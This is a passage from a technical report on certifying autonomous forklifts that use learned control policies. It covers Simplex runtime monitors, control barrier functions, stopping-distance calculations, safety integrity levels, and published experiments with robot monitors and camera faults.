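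The switching rule assumes continuous observation, but a real monitor checks the state at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the truck can be just short of the limit at one check and 15 cm past it at the next, so the monitor has to intervene at 1.725 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) instead presents switching logic for a wheeled delivery robot that predicts where the policy's proposed command would take the robot in one step, and switches if that state lies outside the safe set.

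The formula also assumes the truck keeps a constant speed during the reaction time. If the policy accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, the truck reaches 1.65 m/s and needs 1.83 m to stop. Engineers can include the motor's maximum acceleration in the formula, or make sure the safety chain cuts drive power well before the brakes take hold.

If the floor is wet and the truck can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.70 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the monitor intervenes at 1.575 m, the truck hits the obstacle at 1.06 m/s. No component has failed and the monitor has worked as designed, but the guarantee does not hold because its assumption about braking is false.

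The manufacturer could assume a wet floor everywhere and accept a boundary at 2.70 m. It could also limit the speed to 1.1 m/s, from which the truck stops within 1.575 m even on a wet floor. Requiring the operator to keep the floor dry would preserve speed, but the protective stop would then depend on the cleaning staff.

### Correcting a command before the boundary

A filter that waits for the boundary has to brake hard when it gets there. A control barrier function allows it to act earlier and more gently. Engineers define a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the truck, h can be the spare distance, d − s(v). At every state in the set, at least one available command must satisfy this condition:

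rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all, so the truck cannot leave the set. With the simple choice α(h) = h, a truck approaching a stationary rack has to keep its acceleration a below this limit:

a ≤ (h − v) / (0.3 + v)

At 1.5 m/s, the limit changes with distance as follows:

| Distance to the rack | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
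|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.425 m | 0.51 m/s² |
| 3.075 m | 1.5 m | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 0.925 m | −0.32 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 0.425 m | −0.60 m/s² |
| 1.575 m | 0 | −0.83 m/s² |

The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's own among those that satisfy the condition. At 2.5 m, the filter brakes at 0.32 m/s² if the policy commands a constant speed, but changes nothing if the policy is already braking at 0.5 m/s². This calculation assumes the correction is immediate, so any delay in the drive requires an extra margin.

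Hess and colleagues compare the two kinds of filter for a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The switching filter brakes fully at 3.6 m from the obstacle. The barrier filter begins to brake lightly at 6.6 m, according to their formula. A steeper α would let the vehicle come closer before the barrier filter acted, but it would then have to brake harder.

An alternative is a predictive safety filter, which does not need a large safe set calculated in advance. At every step, it searches for a sequence of commands that stops the truck without a collision. If such a sequence can still follow the policy's command, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the command as little as possible. For the truck at 1.5 m/s, the sequence has to cover at least 1.8 seconds. Hess and colleagues warn that the worst-case computing time and the reliability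 of the search become problems when the equations of motion are nonlinear.

A search can also end without a solution, for instance when somebody suddenly steps into the path. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) apply barrier functions to a robot arm and command maximum braking when this happens.

Optimisation software is much harder to certify than a comparison between a distance and a field length. If such software performs the safety function, its developer must meet IEC 61508-3. A truck manufacturer can avoid most of this work by running the barrier filter on the ordinary computer, where it makes hard stops rarer, and leaving the guaranteed stop to the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. The filter then needs no grade, as long as the protective stop does not rely on it. This looks like the most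 practical arrangement for a truck.

### Which parts carry the grade

For certification, the chain that detects the obstacle, decides to stop and applies the brakes must meet PL d, or SIL 2, by itself, and the policy has no required level.

In the risk formula introduced earlier, the monitor reduces the third factor, the probability that no person or system can control a critical event. Hess and colleagues show that a safety filter could in theory reduce this factor to zero, but only if engineers know all the relevant states, commands and disturbances completely and measure them accurately. They say that in practice a filter can reduce the factor but not eliminate it.

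The earlier example with invented figures shows how much the assumptions matter. A safety chain that failed in one of 10,000 critical events led to one severe injury in 100 million hours. If the floor is wet in one of 1,000 critical events and the truck then always hits the person, wet floors would cause one severe injury in 10 million hours, ten times as many, even if the hardware never failed. A scanner with a higher SIL would not prevent these injuries, so the assessor needs evidence for the assumptions as well as for the components.

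### What the manufacturer has to prove

Sha lists three properties to verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed. On a truck, these properties and the stopping calculation lead to six tasks.

The monitor must be independent of the policy, so that the policy cannot disturb it. Canadian regulation requires nuclear power plants to separate their safety systems completely from their control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. A truck with its own safety controller comes close to this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more compact design on a single chip. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the monitor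 and fallback run in another. A hypervisor, a small program that divides the processor and memory between them, keeps the two apart. This saves space and power, but the monitor's independence then depends on the hypervisor, so an assessor would need evidence for the hypervisor at the monitor's SIL.

Nesti and colleagues treat a late answer from the network as a reason to switch to the fallback. The monitor also needs guaranteed computing time. To provide it, Sha and colleagues suggest either counting the processor time that the untrusted program uses or giving the safety software higher priority. For a group of three computers that check each other, they prove that a faulty leader loses control within two sampling periods after its violation becomes detectable. With periods of 0.1 seconds, this takes up to 0.2 seconds, during which the truck travels up to 30 cm. The engineers have to include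 this delay in the reaction time.

**Authority over the actuators.** In the design by Sha and colleagues, the safety unit handles all communication between the untrusted software and the rest of the system, which can include devices. Without this control, the safety unit could not hold the machine in a safe condition. If a truck's policy can send throttle commands straight to the motor controller, those commands may conflict with a stop request from the monitor. Contactors that cut power to the drive motor remove this conflict, but they don't affect the steering. If the steering motor keeps its power, the policy can go on turning the wheels during the 1.8-second stop and swing the tail into someone beside the truck.

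**Sensing.** To study disturbances in the machine's motion separately, Hess and colleagues assume that the state can be measured perfectly and that the harmful states are known exactly. Real sensors have errors, but a monitor can allow for them if they have a limit. For example, if the speed reading can be up to 0.05 m/s too low and the distance reading up to 5 cm too high, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to intervene at 1.87 m instead of 1.575 m.

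If the sensor does not see a person at all, because they are behind a rack or leaning out above the scanner's plane, they are missing from the measured state and the filter treats the space as free. With a blind corner 1 m ahead, the truck would always have to slow to about 1.1 m/s to be safe, even if no one is there. A manufacturer might add a neural network to detect people whom the scanner misses, but this would put a learned component back into the safety function.

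The proof holds only if the truck brakes at the assumed 1 m/s² or more. On a 3% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.29 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance from 1.575 m to 2.04 m. The manufacturer therefore has to test the truck with its heaviest load and worn brakes on the steepest permitted slope, and the operator has to check the brakes during the truck's life.

Even when the monitor and the policy run on separate hardware, a common cause outside the truck can make both fail. Spilled water, for example, can lengthen the stopping distance and produce reflections that interfere with the policy's cameras. The policy is then most likely to make an unsafe decision when the monitor's calculation is also wrong.

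### Retraining without recertifying the monitor

Because the proof holds for every possible policy, it still holds when the policy is updated. Simplex was originally designed to make such updates safe. Sha and colleagues invited audiences to rewrite the software that balanced an inverted pendulum and insert any errors they liked, and report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the architecture to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

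*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) similarly claims that engineers can analyse and test the software layer supervising a robot's AI agent without changing the agent. In simulation, this layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, so a monitor that can be tested separately can still miss some.

For a truck, the claim holds for the monitor itself, provided the safety chain enforces every limit used in the calculation. For instance, if only the old policy kept the truck below 1.5 m/s, a faster new policy could make the protective field too short. The overspeed detection described earlier prevents this, as long as the field allows for the delay before the detection acts. The same applies to limits on acceleration, steering and fork height.

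The claim is much weaker for the truck as a whole. A new version of the policy may trigger the protective stop more often, which wears out the contactors and changes the demand rate that puts the policy at level C in TR 5469. It may also behave in ways the monitor does not cover, such as turning sharply beside people. If developers train the policy with the monitor active and a protective stop reduces the reward only slightly, the policy may learn to drive at full speed until the monitor stops the truck. The manufacturer can keep the monitor's certificate after retraining, but should check how often the new policy triggers the protective stop and reassess the hazards outside the monitor's scope.

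Sha and colleagues introduce new software in stages. The new program first runs beside the old one on the same inputs, and the system observes its outputs without using them. Once the outputs have settled, the system switches to the new program, and it can return to the old one if the switch fails. A truck manufacturer could use this procedure to find gross errors in a new policy, but it would not show how the policy behaves in positions the old version never reached.

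Nesti and colleagues go further and suggest that developers could refine a network on the physical machine while the monitor protects it. This is reasonable on a closed test site, but for trucks in service it conflicts with TR 5469's limits on learning during operation.

Recertification can also become necessary without retraining. In *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that a change in the surroundings can invalidate a certified baseline even if the network's parameters stay the same. Their scheme is only a proposal, but the truck's braking calculation supports the point. If the operator applies a floor coating that halves the available braking, the monitor's guarantee is void. A new floor may therefore require more re-examination of the monitor than a new policy does.

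### Large margins and repeated stops

A safe set has to cover the worst case, which can make a truck too cautious to be useful. The stopping distance of 1.575 m is enough for a stationary person, which is all that ISO 3691-4 requires. If someone walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s during the 1.8-second stop, the monitor needs another 2.88 m, for a total of about 4.5 m, and the truck would hardly move in a busy aisle.

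Parma and colleagues face the same problem with robot arms. The conventional method for keeping an arm away from people assumes that a person continues to approach at a constant speed. In their simulation, an arm using this method averaged 15% of its planned speed. Their barrier function also uses the person's measured acceleration, so the arm can take account of someone who is slowing down. However, the acceleration measurement then becomes part of the safety function, and an error in it could cause a collision. A smaller margin generally requires more assumptions, and the manufacturer has to prove each of them.

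Another objection is chattering, the rapid switching that occurs when the fallback moves the machine away from the boundary and the policy drives it back. Switching between two controllers can even make a machine unstable when each controller is stable on its own. Jäger and colleagues therefore keep the fallback in control for a minimum dwell time. The policy regains control only when this time has passed and its next command would keep the robot inside the safe set. A longer dwell time reduces chattering, but the machine then spends more time under the slower fallback.

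*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands to avoid sudden transitions. Blending does not automatically preserve the guarantee. If the fallback brakes at 1 m/s² and the policy accelerates at 0.5 m/s², an equal blend brakes at 0.25 m/s², and the truck needs 4.5 m to stop from 1.5 m/s even with no reaction delay. The fallback must have full control by the time the truck reaches the boundary.

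If the fallback only brakes, chattering is mainly a nuisance. The truck stops in front of a pallet and waits, then the policy drives it at the pallet again. This wastes time and wears the contactors, but each stop ends in a safe state. Chattering is more serious if the fallback also steers, because rapid changes of direction could tip a raised load.

### Computing the set and choosing the hazards

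The truck's safe set has only two variables, so it fits in a one-line formula. For more complicated motion, Hess and colleagues describe Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats the problem as a game between one player who chooses commands to avoid harm and another who chooses the worst possible disturbances. The method finds the largest safe set, which gives the filter that intervenes least, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

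A grid with 100 steps each for distance, speed, steering angle, fork height, and a person's position and velocity, each in two directions, would have 10¹⁶ combinations. A computer processing a million per second would need about 300 years for a single pass. Engineers can divide the problem into smaller parts or use a finer grid only where it matters. They can also construct a barrier function by hand, but these functions usually cover much less than the largest safe set.

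Hess and colleagues concede that proving a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller, which would remove the main reason for using a monitor. This objection is strong for a monitor that has to calculate how a truck can swerve around several people, but weak for one that brakes in a straight line, because engineers can check the formula by hand and the stopping distance on a test track.

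A safety filter also protects only against the harm its designers specified. Hess and colleagues stress that it does not replace hazard identification, which has to come first. The formula for the truck contains distance and speed but not the load. If the manufacturer fitted stronger brakes that achieve 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 1.5 m/s would fall to about 0.83 m. But a rigid stack of cartons with its centre of gravity 1.5 m above the forks and 0.4 m behind its front edge tips forward at about 2.6 m/s², so the truck would stop in time but drop its load on the person in front of it.

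Standstill is not always safe either. If the truck has already pinned someone against a rack, stopping keeps that person trapped, and the truck has to move back to release them. Engineers can add such cases to the safe set, which adds variables and makes the proof harder, or they can cover each one with a separate safety function that needs its own sensors and grade.

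## Experiments with learned controllers and runtime monitors

The proof for a safety filter holds for any policy, so it does not show how often a real policy triggers the filter or how much work the machine loses as a result. Those figures have to come from experiments. Researchers have mostly tested robot arms, humanoids and small warehouse robots, so each result needs some adapting before it applies to a forklift.

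### Success rates hide unsafe runs

Robot benchmarks usually count a run as successful if the robot reaches its goal in time, whatever it hits on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored safety separately. It tested 24 vision-language-action policies without a monitor in two existing robot-arm simulators, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). A run was unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 N, the robot moved an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilted by more than 15°. A limit did not apply if the task required breaking it, so a robot could tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

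Eighteen policies attempted the tabletop tasks 800 times each. Fifteen succeeded more than 90% of the time, but between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, where nine policies made 900 attempts each, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one limit. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in the kitchen, 81.9%, but ranked sixth for safety. Five kitchen policies that started from the same positions had success rates ranging from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their shares of safe runs were all between 48.9% and 52.0%.

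These percentages depend heavily on the limits. A run that nudges a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as unsafe, as does one that hits a shelf with 500 N. The simulated rooms contain no people, and the simulators smooth out short impacts, so the results are not injury rates. In four tasks, even the best policy broke a limit in more than half of its successful runs, which suggests that those tasks may be hard to do without contact. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 6% to 34%.

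The timing of the violations matters more for monitor design. Excessive force typically lasted for one control step on the tabletop and four in the kitchen, at most 200 milliseconds, with little gradual increase beforehand. A monitor that waits for the force to cross a limit therefore acts after the impact. A truck that detects people with a contact bumper has the same problem, so the stopping calculation uses distance and speed.

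Fan and colleagues also used their safety scores to train π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They gave it 607 pairs of successful runs and trained it to prefer the safe run in each pair to the unsafe one. On 200 test runs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions of the training, and task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This training takes little effort and reduces the demand on a monitor, but a monitor is still needed because about one run in eleven was unsafe.

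### Black and frozen camera images

A policy that behaves well with working cameras can become dangerous when one fails. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the policies π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T in LIBERO for their paper *Blackout vs. Freeze*. Each policy receives images from a camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The researchers either blacked out one camera's image or froze it at the last frame before the fault, and ran 450 attempts per condition.

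π0.5 and GR00T normally succeed in well over 90% of attempts. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of attempts and GR00T in 51.6%. When the wrist camera's image was black, both succeeded in only 12% to 13%. With a frozen image, success rates were below 10% for the scene camera and below 4% for the wrist camera.

A low success rate matters more when the robot behaves unsafely instead of simply stopping, as it often did with a frozen wrist camera. With a black wrist camera from the start, π0.5 disturbed other objects in 5.3% of attempts and never pressed on anything with more than 100 N for five steps in a row. With a frozen wrist camera, it disturbed objects in 42.7% of attempts and pressed that hard for that long in 36.0%. GR00T exceeded at least one joint's speed limit in 3.3% of attempts with a black wrist camera and in 82.0% with a frozen one.

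The frozen image is also harder to detect from the commands. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the policies moved the arm in almost the same direction as with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were almost unrelated. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the commands look normal for about a second. A truck at 1.5 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time, which is nearly the stopping distance of the loaded truck in the earlier example.

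Many proposals for monitoring a network rely on an out-of-distribution detector, a program that estimates how closely an input resembles the training data. Such a detector should easily flag a black image, but it could accept a frozen image indefinitely, because that image may show an ordinary aisle. A much simpler check works better for frozen images. The camera numbers every image, and the monitor stops the truck if the number does not change. This takes a few lines of conventional code, which a manufacturer can certify far more easily than a second network.

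Readings from the robot's joints helped when an image was missing. If the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, GR00T dropped the object in 6.7% of attempts with these readings and 42.7% without them. A truck's policy could similarly use measured speed, steering angle and fork height, although it could not locate people from these measurements.

Suh and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene camera and five with a frozen scene camera. It failed every time when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have.

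Training a policy on black images, or replacing the faulty image data inside the network, improved success in some conditions but could also increase unintended contact. Continuing the task after a camera fault is therefore a questionable goal for a truck, because the truck can stop instead. Its scanner chain still works after the fault because it does not use the cameras.

### A heavy robot that switches controllers

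Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, tested a monitor on a 6,000 kg wheeled robot, about the weight of a large forklift, at Tampere University. They refer to ISO 3691 and modeled the monitor on the backup architecture in TR 5469.

The learned part of the controller consists of one small network for each side of the robot. Each network receives the desired wheel speed and outputs a speed for the electric motor, which drives the wheels through a hydraulic system. The researchers chose networks because the hydraulics are hard to describe with equations. Each network has about 1,400 parameters and was trained on a million measurements.

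The monitor compares the actual speed of each side with the desired speed. The permitted error begins at 0.04 m/s and shrinks to 0.02 m/s within seconds. If the error exceeds this limit, the monitor switches to an adaptive controller, which needs no model of the hydraulics and has a wider permitted error that shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04 m/s. If the adaptive controller exceeds its own limit, the robot shuts down. The monitor does not switch back during the session, which prevents the chattering described earlier but also means that one brief disturbance makes the robot less accurate until somebody restarts the system.

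Shahna and Mattila report one run for each of three experiments:

- The networks drove the robot around a circle of 6 m radius for 200 seconds and stayed within the tighter limit.
- The adaptive controller drove the same circle less accurately, overshooting the desired speed by 0.03 m/s at the start. It stayed within its limit when the researchers raised the motor command by 8%.
- On an S-shaped path, the networks drove until the researchers raised the command by 15% after 82 seconds. The error exceeded the tighter limit, and the adaptive controller took over and finished the run.

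The experiment used real hardware and speed sensors, and the switch worked. However, the robot was moving at only about 0.15 m/s, a tenth of the truck's speed in the earlier examples. At that speed, a 15% disturbance is about 0.02 m/s, just enough to reach the limit. No reported run triggered the shutdown, the part most like a truck's protective stop.

The monitor also checks only whether the robot follows its speed command. If the robot is commanded to drive into a person at 0.15 m/s and does so at that speed, the monitor will not intervene. On a truck it would not replace the scanner, but it would be useful for detecting a brake or drive fault early, and a version on safety-rated hardware could contribute to overspeed detection.

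### Checking every command against a table

In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that accounts for obstacles. Their robot arm learns a movement, such as drawing a letter, from human demonstrations. The monitor divides the positions and velocities of the arm's hand into a grid of cells. Before the task, a program works backwards from the goal to find every cell from which some acceleration is certain to bring the hand closer to the goal without a collision. This must hold for every disturbance within set bounds. The program stores the suitable accelerations for each cell in a table.

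Ten times a second, the monitor predicts which cells the hand could reach under the command that follows the learned movement. If all of them are in the collection, it passes the command. Otherwise, it chooses the acceleration from the table that keeps the movement closest to the learned one. The hand can therefore go around an obstacle and return to its path, whereas a braking monitor would stop it in front of the obstacle.

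The researchers ran 300 simulated trials with ten movements, three learning methods and ten starting positions. Most of the trials included fixed obstacles, pushes against the arm or both. They compared the monitor with an existing filter based on control barrier functions:

| Result in 300 trials | Table-based monitor | Barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 95.67% | 65.67% |
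| Collided | 0% | 18.0% |
| Exceeded the acceleration limit | 0% | 43.33% |
| Returned to the learned path | 93.33% | 53.33% |

The comparison probably understates how well the barrier filter can perform. Kumar and colleagues used the settings from its original publication and allowed it to violate the safety condition when it could find no other solution. Zero collisions in 300 trials is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to 1% at 95% confidence. The proof is stronger evidence for the table than the trials, which mainly test whether the researchers implemented it correctly.

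The hand moved less smoothly with this monitor. Its acceleration varied about twelve times as much as with the barrier filter, because the table contains only a limited set of accelerations. The failures were mainly timeouts and joint-limit violations. The grid describes only the hand, so the monitor can select a command that is safe for the hand but bends a joint too far. A truck monitor would have the same problem if it protected the forks but did not protect the tail.

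On a real arm, the monitor avoided a simulated moving obstacle and was given its exact position. The system requested a new table every 400 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm. The guarantee holds only if the surroundings change no faster than the table is updated. If the program finds no table that works, the robot may also carry out the original command without any guarantee. A certified truck would instead have to cut drive power whenever it had no valid table.

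### How much throughput a better prediction saves

The cost of a monitor depends partly on what it assumes about people. Parma and colleagues measured this with the barrier function described earlier, which takes account of a person's acceleration. Three controllers carried out the same pick-and-place work in simulation for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, with the same recording of a person moving nearby:

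| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit, fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% |
| Barrier function, limited distance from the path | 789 | 92.91% |

The robot completed about 19 laps with the barrier function that limited its distance from the path for every one with the conventional method. The controller that could leave the path freely was the fastest, but it swerved into the person's workspace. On a truck, such a swerve could use up the clearance the operator relied on to classify the zone, so a limit on sideways movement looks essential for any filter that steers.

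In tests with a real arm, a depth camera and a radar sensor, however, the person was sometimes already closer than the minimum distance while the arm was still moving towards them. The person had approached too quickly for the arm to reverse in time, because its acceleration is limited. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance for such cases, which would reduce the gain in throughput.

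Their software also failed to find a solution within its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, and repeated the previous command when this happened. At 500 cycles per second, that is about seven times an hour. A single repeated command is harmless, since an arm moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 mm in one cycle, but an assessor would want to know how many failures can occur in a row. The program ran in Python on a fast desktop processor, so a manufacturer would have to rewrite it for a safety controller and demonstrate its timing again.

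The arm in this experiment followed a conventional program. The result gives some indication of how much a monitor reduces performance, but the same monitor might intervene more often with a learned policy that moves the arm towards people.

### Learned barrier functions in a warehouse

*Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a truck's normal work. Up to four wheeled robots drove between charging stations, pick-up points and drop-off points while people walked among them. The barrier functions were themselves neural networks, trained on about ten minutes of driving for each type of robot and 30 minutes of two people walking.

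The researchers combined separate recordings in software to produce examples of danger without endangering anyone. They labelled a moment unsafe if a robot's path and a person's path came within 0.7 m of each other. The moments just before that were harder to label, because the robot might still have been able to avoid the person. The researchers counted such a moment as safe only if some command would have led to a state that was both safe and similar to the training data, and they used an out-of-distribution detector to check the similarity.

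While driving, a robot evaluates 15 to 35 combinations of speed and turning rate. One network predicts the position each combination would lead to, and a barrier network scores that position. The robot discards every combination with an unsafe score and picks the remaining one that best serves its goal.

Farrell and colleagues tested 27 combinations of speed, number of robots and obstacles, ten times each. The robots reached their goals in all 270 runs without a collision, and the average closest distance in every setting was at least 0.77 m. With a maximum speed of 1.0 m/s, they averaged between 0.90 and 0.99 m/s. In the larger warehouse test, two pedestrians lengthened the route of four robots by 9%, from 17.9 to 19.5 m. For two faster robots, the increase was 19%. The loss in performance is therefore small compared with that of a truck that halts whenever somebody comes near.

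The sensing was much better than a truck would get from its own sensors, which have the blind spots described earlier. A motion-capture system measured the position of every robot and person, so nobody could be hidden behind a rack or missing from a camera's training data.

A neural certificate is a network trained to act as a barrier function. Despite the name, the network is not guaranteed to satisfy the barrier condition between recorded states, because training penalises violations only at those states. The check while driving relies on a second network's prediction of the robot's movement, so it can only be as good as that prediction. Farrell and colleagues use the out-of-distribution detector only during training. While the robot is driving, a person who runs or crosses on a bicycle therefore receives a score like anyone else, with no warning that the training data contained no such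 people.

The network for fixed obstacles is small enough that a manufacturer could try to prove that it satisfies the barrier condition over its whole input range. It has five inputs and about 1,300 parameters, similar in size to the safety certificates in the 2026 verification competition. The proof would be considerably harder for the pedestrian network, which has nine inputs and about 18,000 parameters.

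Farrell and colleagues did not run their robots without the barrier networks, so the number of collisions the networks prevented is unknown. The other three experiments with monitors also lack a comparison with the monitor off. Kumar and colleagues compared two filters, Parma and colleagues compared three protected controllers, and Shahna and Mattila did not run their networks without the monitor after the disturbance. A test that isolates the monitor's effect would run one learned policy twice from each starting position, once with the monitor on and once with it off, and count collisions, unnecessary interventions and completed tasks. For a certified truck, this comparison is less important than the proof, but a manufacturer needs it to estimate how often the protective stop will be needed.

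### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

All of the truck's safety functions depend on its ability to brake. A humanoid robot falls over if somebody cuts its power, so it needs a controller that brings it to a stable stance. This does not work from every posture. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. Three of the seven authors work at Siemens.

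The robot, a Unitree G1, picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down. Its stopping controller has no information about the surroundings, so the robot can hit the cart when moving its arms into the final posture. The researchers copied the robot's state at many moments into a simulator and ran the stopping controller from each state. They labelled a state safe if the simulated robot reached the final posture without falling or colliding. They then collected more examples around the states the network misclassified. This targeted sampling reached roughly the same accuracy as uniform sampling with 42% less data.

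The network produces a score, and a threshold determines when it raises an alarm. The accuracies in the paper translate into these error rates in simulation:

| Threshold | False alarms (share of safe states) | Misses (share of unsafe states) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 38.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.49 | 21.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.51 | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.53 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.55 | 3.2% | 10.9% |
| 0.57 | 1.1% | 18.5% |

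At the most cautious setting, the network misses very little but raises an alarm in more than a third of safe states. A single task takes about 7,500 steps, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would make very little progress. Nobody has measured this directly, because Sun and colleagues leave the connection between the monitor and the robot's controller to future work.

On five new runs recorded from the real robot, a version of the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. The researchers describe this caution as desirable. False alarms are safer than missed unsafe states, but uniform sampling from the same number of runs missed only slightly more unsafe states (6.7%) and raised fewer false alarms (22.7%).

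Unfamiliar conditions impaired the monitor more. In a separate simulation test, the monitor missed 11.2% of unsafe states with normal floor friction and 25.3% with unusually high friction. The feet gripped the floor so firmly that the robot tripped over them as it stopped, which had not happened in training. Changes to the joints and motors made almost no difference. A certified truck would therefore need evidence for every floor it might use, because a test on one floor would be weak evidence of safety on another.

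*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses its predictions to select the control mode. The robot tries to stop upright only if two learned estimates have passed their thresholds at each of the last few checks. A single failed check switches it to a mode in which the joints only dampen the fall. Requiring several consecutive passes filters out brief noise, but it does not help if the network misjudges a posture for longer than those checks last.

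A false alarm may make a humanoid fall when it could have stayed standing, whereas a truck only loses time. Trucks therefore rarely need a monitor of this type. The exception is a truck with a raised load, because hard braking can throw the load forwards. Even then, a formula based on fork height and speed is probably easier to certify than a network.

### Why a confidence score is not a SIL

Sun and colleagues define their score as the probability of a safe stop, but a lower threshold produces more alarms in their results, so the score there evidently measures danger. It ranks the states usefully, but a score of 0.57 does not mean a 57% probability of danger. Between the thresholds of 0.47 and 0.49 lie 16.5% of the safe states and 0.9% of the unsafe ones. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe states overall, only about 5% of the states in this band are unsafe, whereas a true probability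 would be around 48%. Between 0.55 and 0.57, about 79% are unsafe.

Calibration can partly correct this. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* sets its thresholds by split-conformal calibration, which uses examples kept out of the training to keep the error rate on new cases below a chosen limit on average. The method requires new cases to resemble the calibration examples, and a floor with different friction would break that condition. The threshold for the probability of a successful stop is also only 0.90, so even with a perfect estimate, the robot could attempt an upright stop with a one in ten chance of failure.

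Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor achieves the risk reduction SIL 2 requires because it recognises over 99% of unsafe states. The 99% figure probably comes from a scale in IEC 61508 for safety functions that are needed at most once a year, on which SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands. A truck's protective stop is needed much more often, so IEC 62061 limits its dangerous failures per hour. A monitor that misses 0.62% of demands, the rate behind the first row of the table, would fail dangerously 6.2 × 10⁻³ times an hour if a demand arose every hour. This is 6,200 times the upper limit for SIL 2. To stay within the limit, demands would have to be at least 6,200 hours apart.

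The calculation is not quite right because it treats each state as a separate demand. A robot passes through many states on its way to an unsafe posture, and one alarm in time is enough, so the miss rate per event could be lower than the rate per state. But neighbouring states produce similar inputs to the network, so if it misses one it will probably miss the next. Only a test that counts whole events can determine the miss rate per event. Because these misses are systematic failures, even a low rate would not satisfy the requirements for software, architecture and hardware.

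A truck manufacturer can avoid all of this by placing the learned monitor outside the safety function, like the barrier filter described earlier, and allowing it only to slow the truck when it predicts a problem. Its misses then don't make the truck less safe, and its false alarms only slow the truck unnecessarily. This holds only as long as nobody shortens the protective field because the truck now seems to slow down in time by itself.

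## Statistical tests of learned person detection

The hardest objection to certifying a runtime monitor in place of the policy is that the monitor can prevent a collision only if its sensors detect the person. A truck's laser scanner misses people and obstacles above its scanning plane, such as a roller door that has stopped at mast height. It also cannot tell a person from an object. It detects both an ankle and a pallet block only as reflections at a measured distance, so the truck has to stop for both.

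Developers who want to close these gaps use cameras and neural networks, but this puts a learned component back into the safety function, so they face the original certification problem again.

### What learning adds to the sensor

A forklift can detect objects in the blind space above the scanner's plane without machine learning. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites with a three-dimensional laser sensor. A program groups neighbouring points into objects, tracks them and predicts whether they will cross the forklift's path. If so, the forklift stops and stays stationary until an operator releases it. The program does not need to classify an object, so it can respond to a hanging beam as well as to a person. A manufacturer would still have to certify the sensor and the software, but an assessor could trace the software step by step.

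However, such a truck stops for everything. In a technical post on robot safety, NVIDIA gives the example of a forklift that crawls or stops while loading a trailer because its sensors mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. A truck that keeps moving beside a wall but stops for a person must distinguish the two, and a trained network is most useful for making this distinction.

### What counts as a miss

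Developers usually score a detector image by image. Wang, Wang and colleagues do this in *Monitoring RAS operation*, practical guidance published by the University of York. They tested a network on 8,007 overhead images of a robot arm and its operator, half of them simulated. Their measures include recall (the share of actual people that the network finds) and how much its boxes overlap the true ones.

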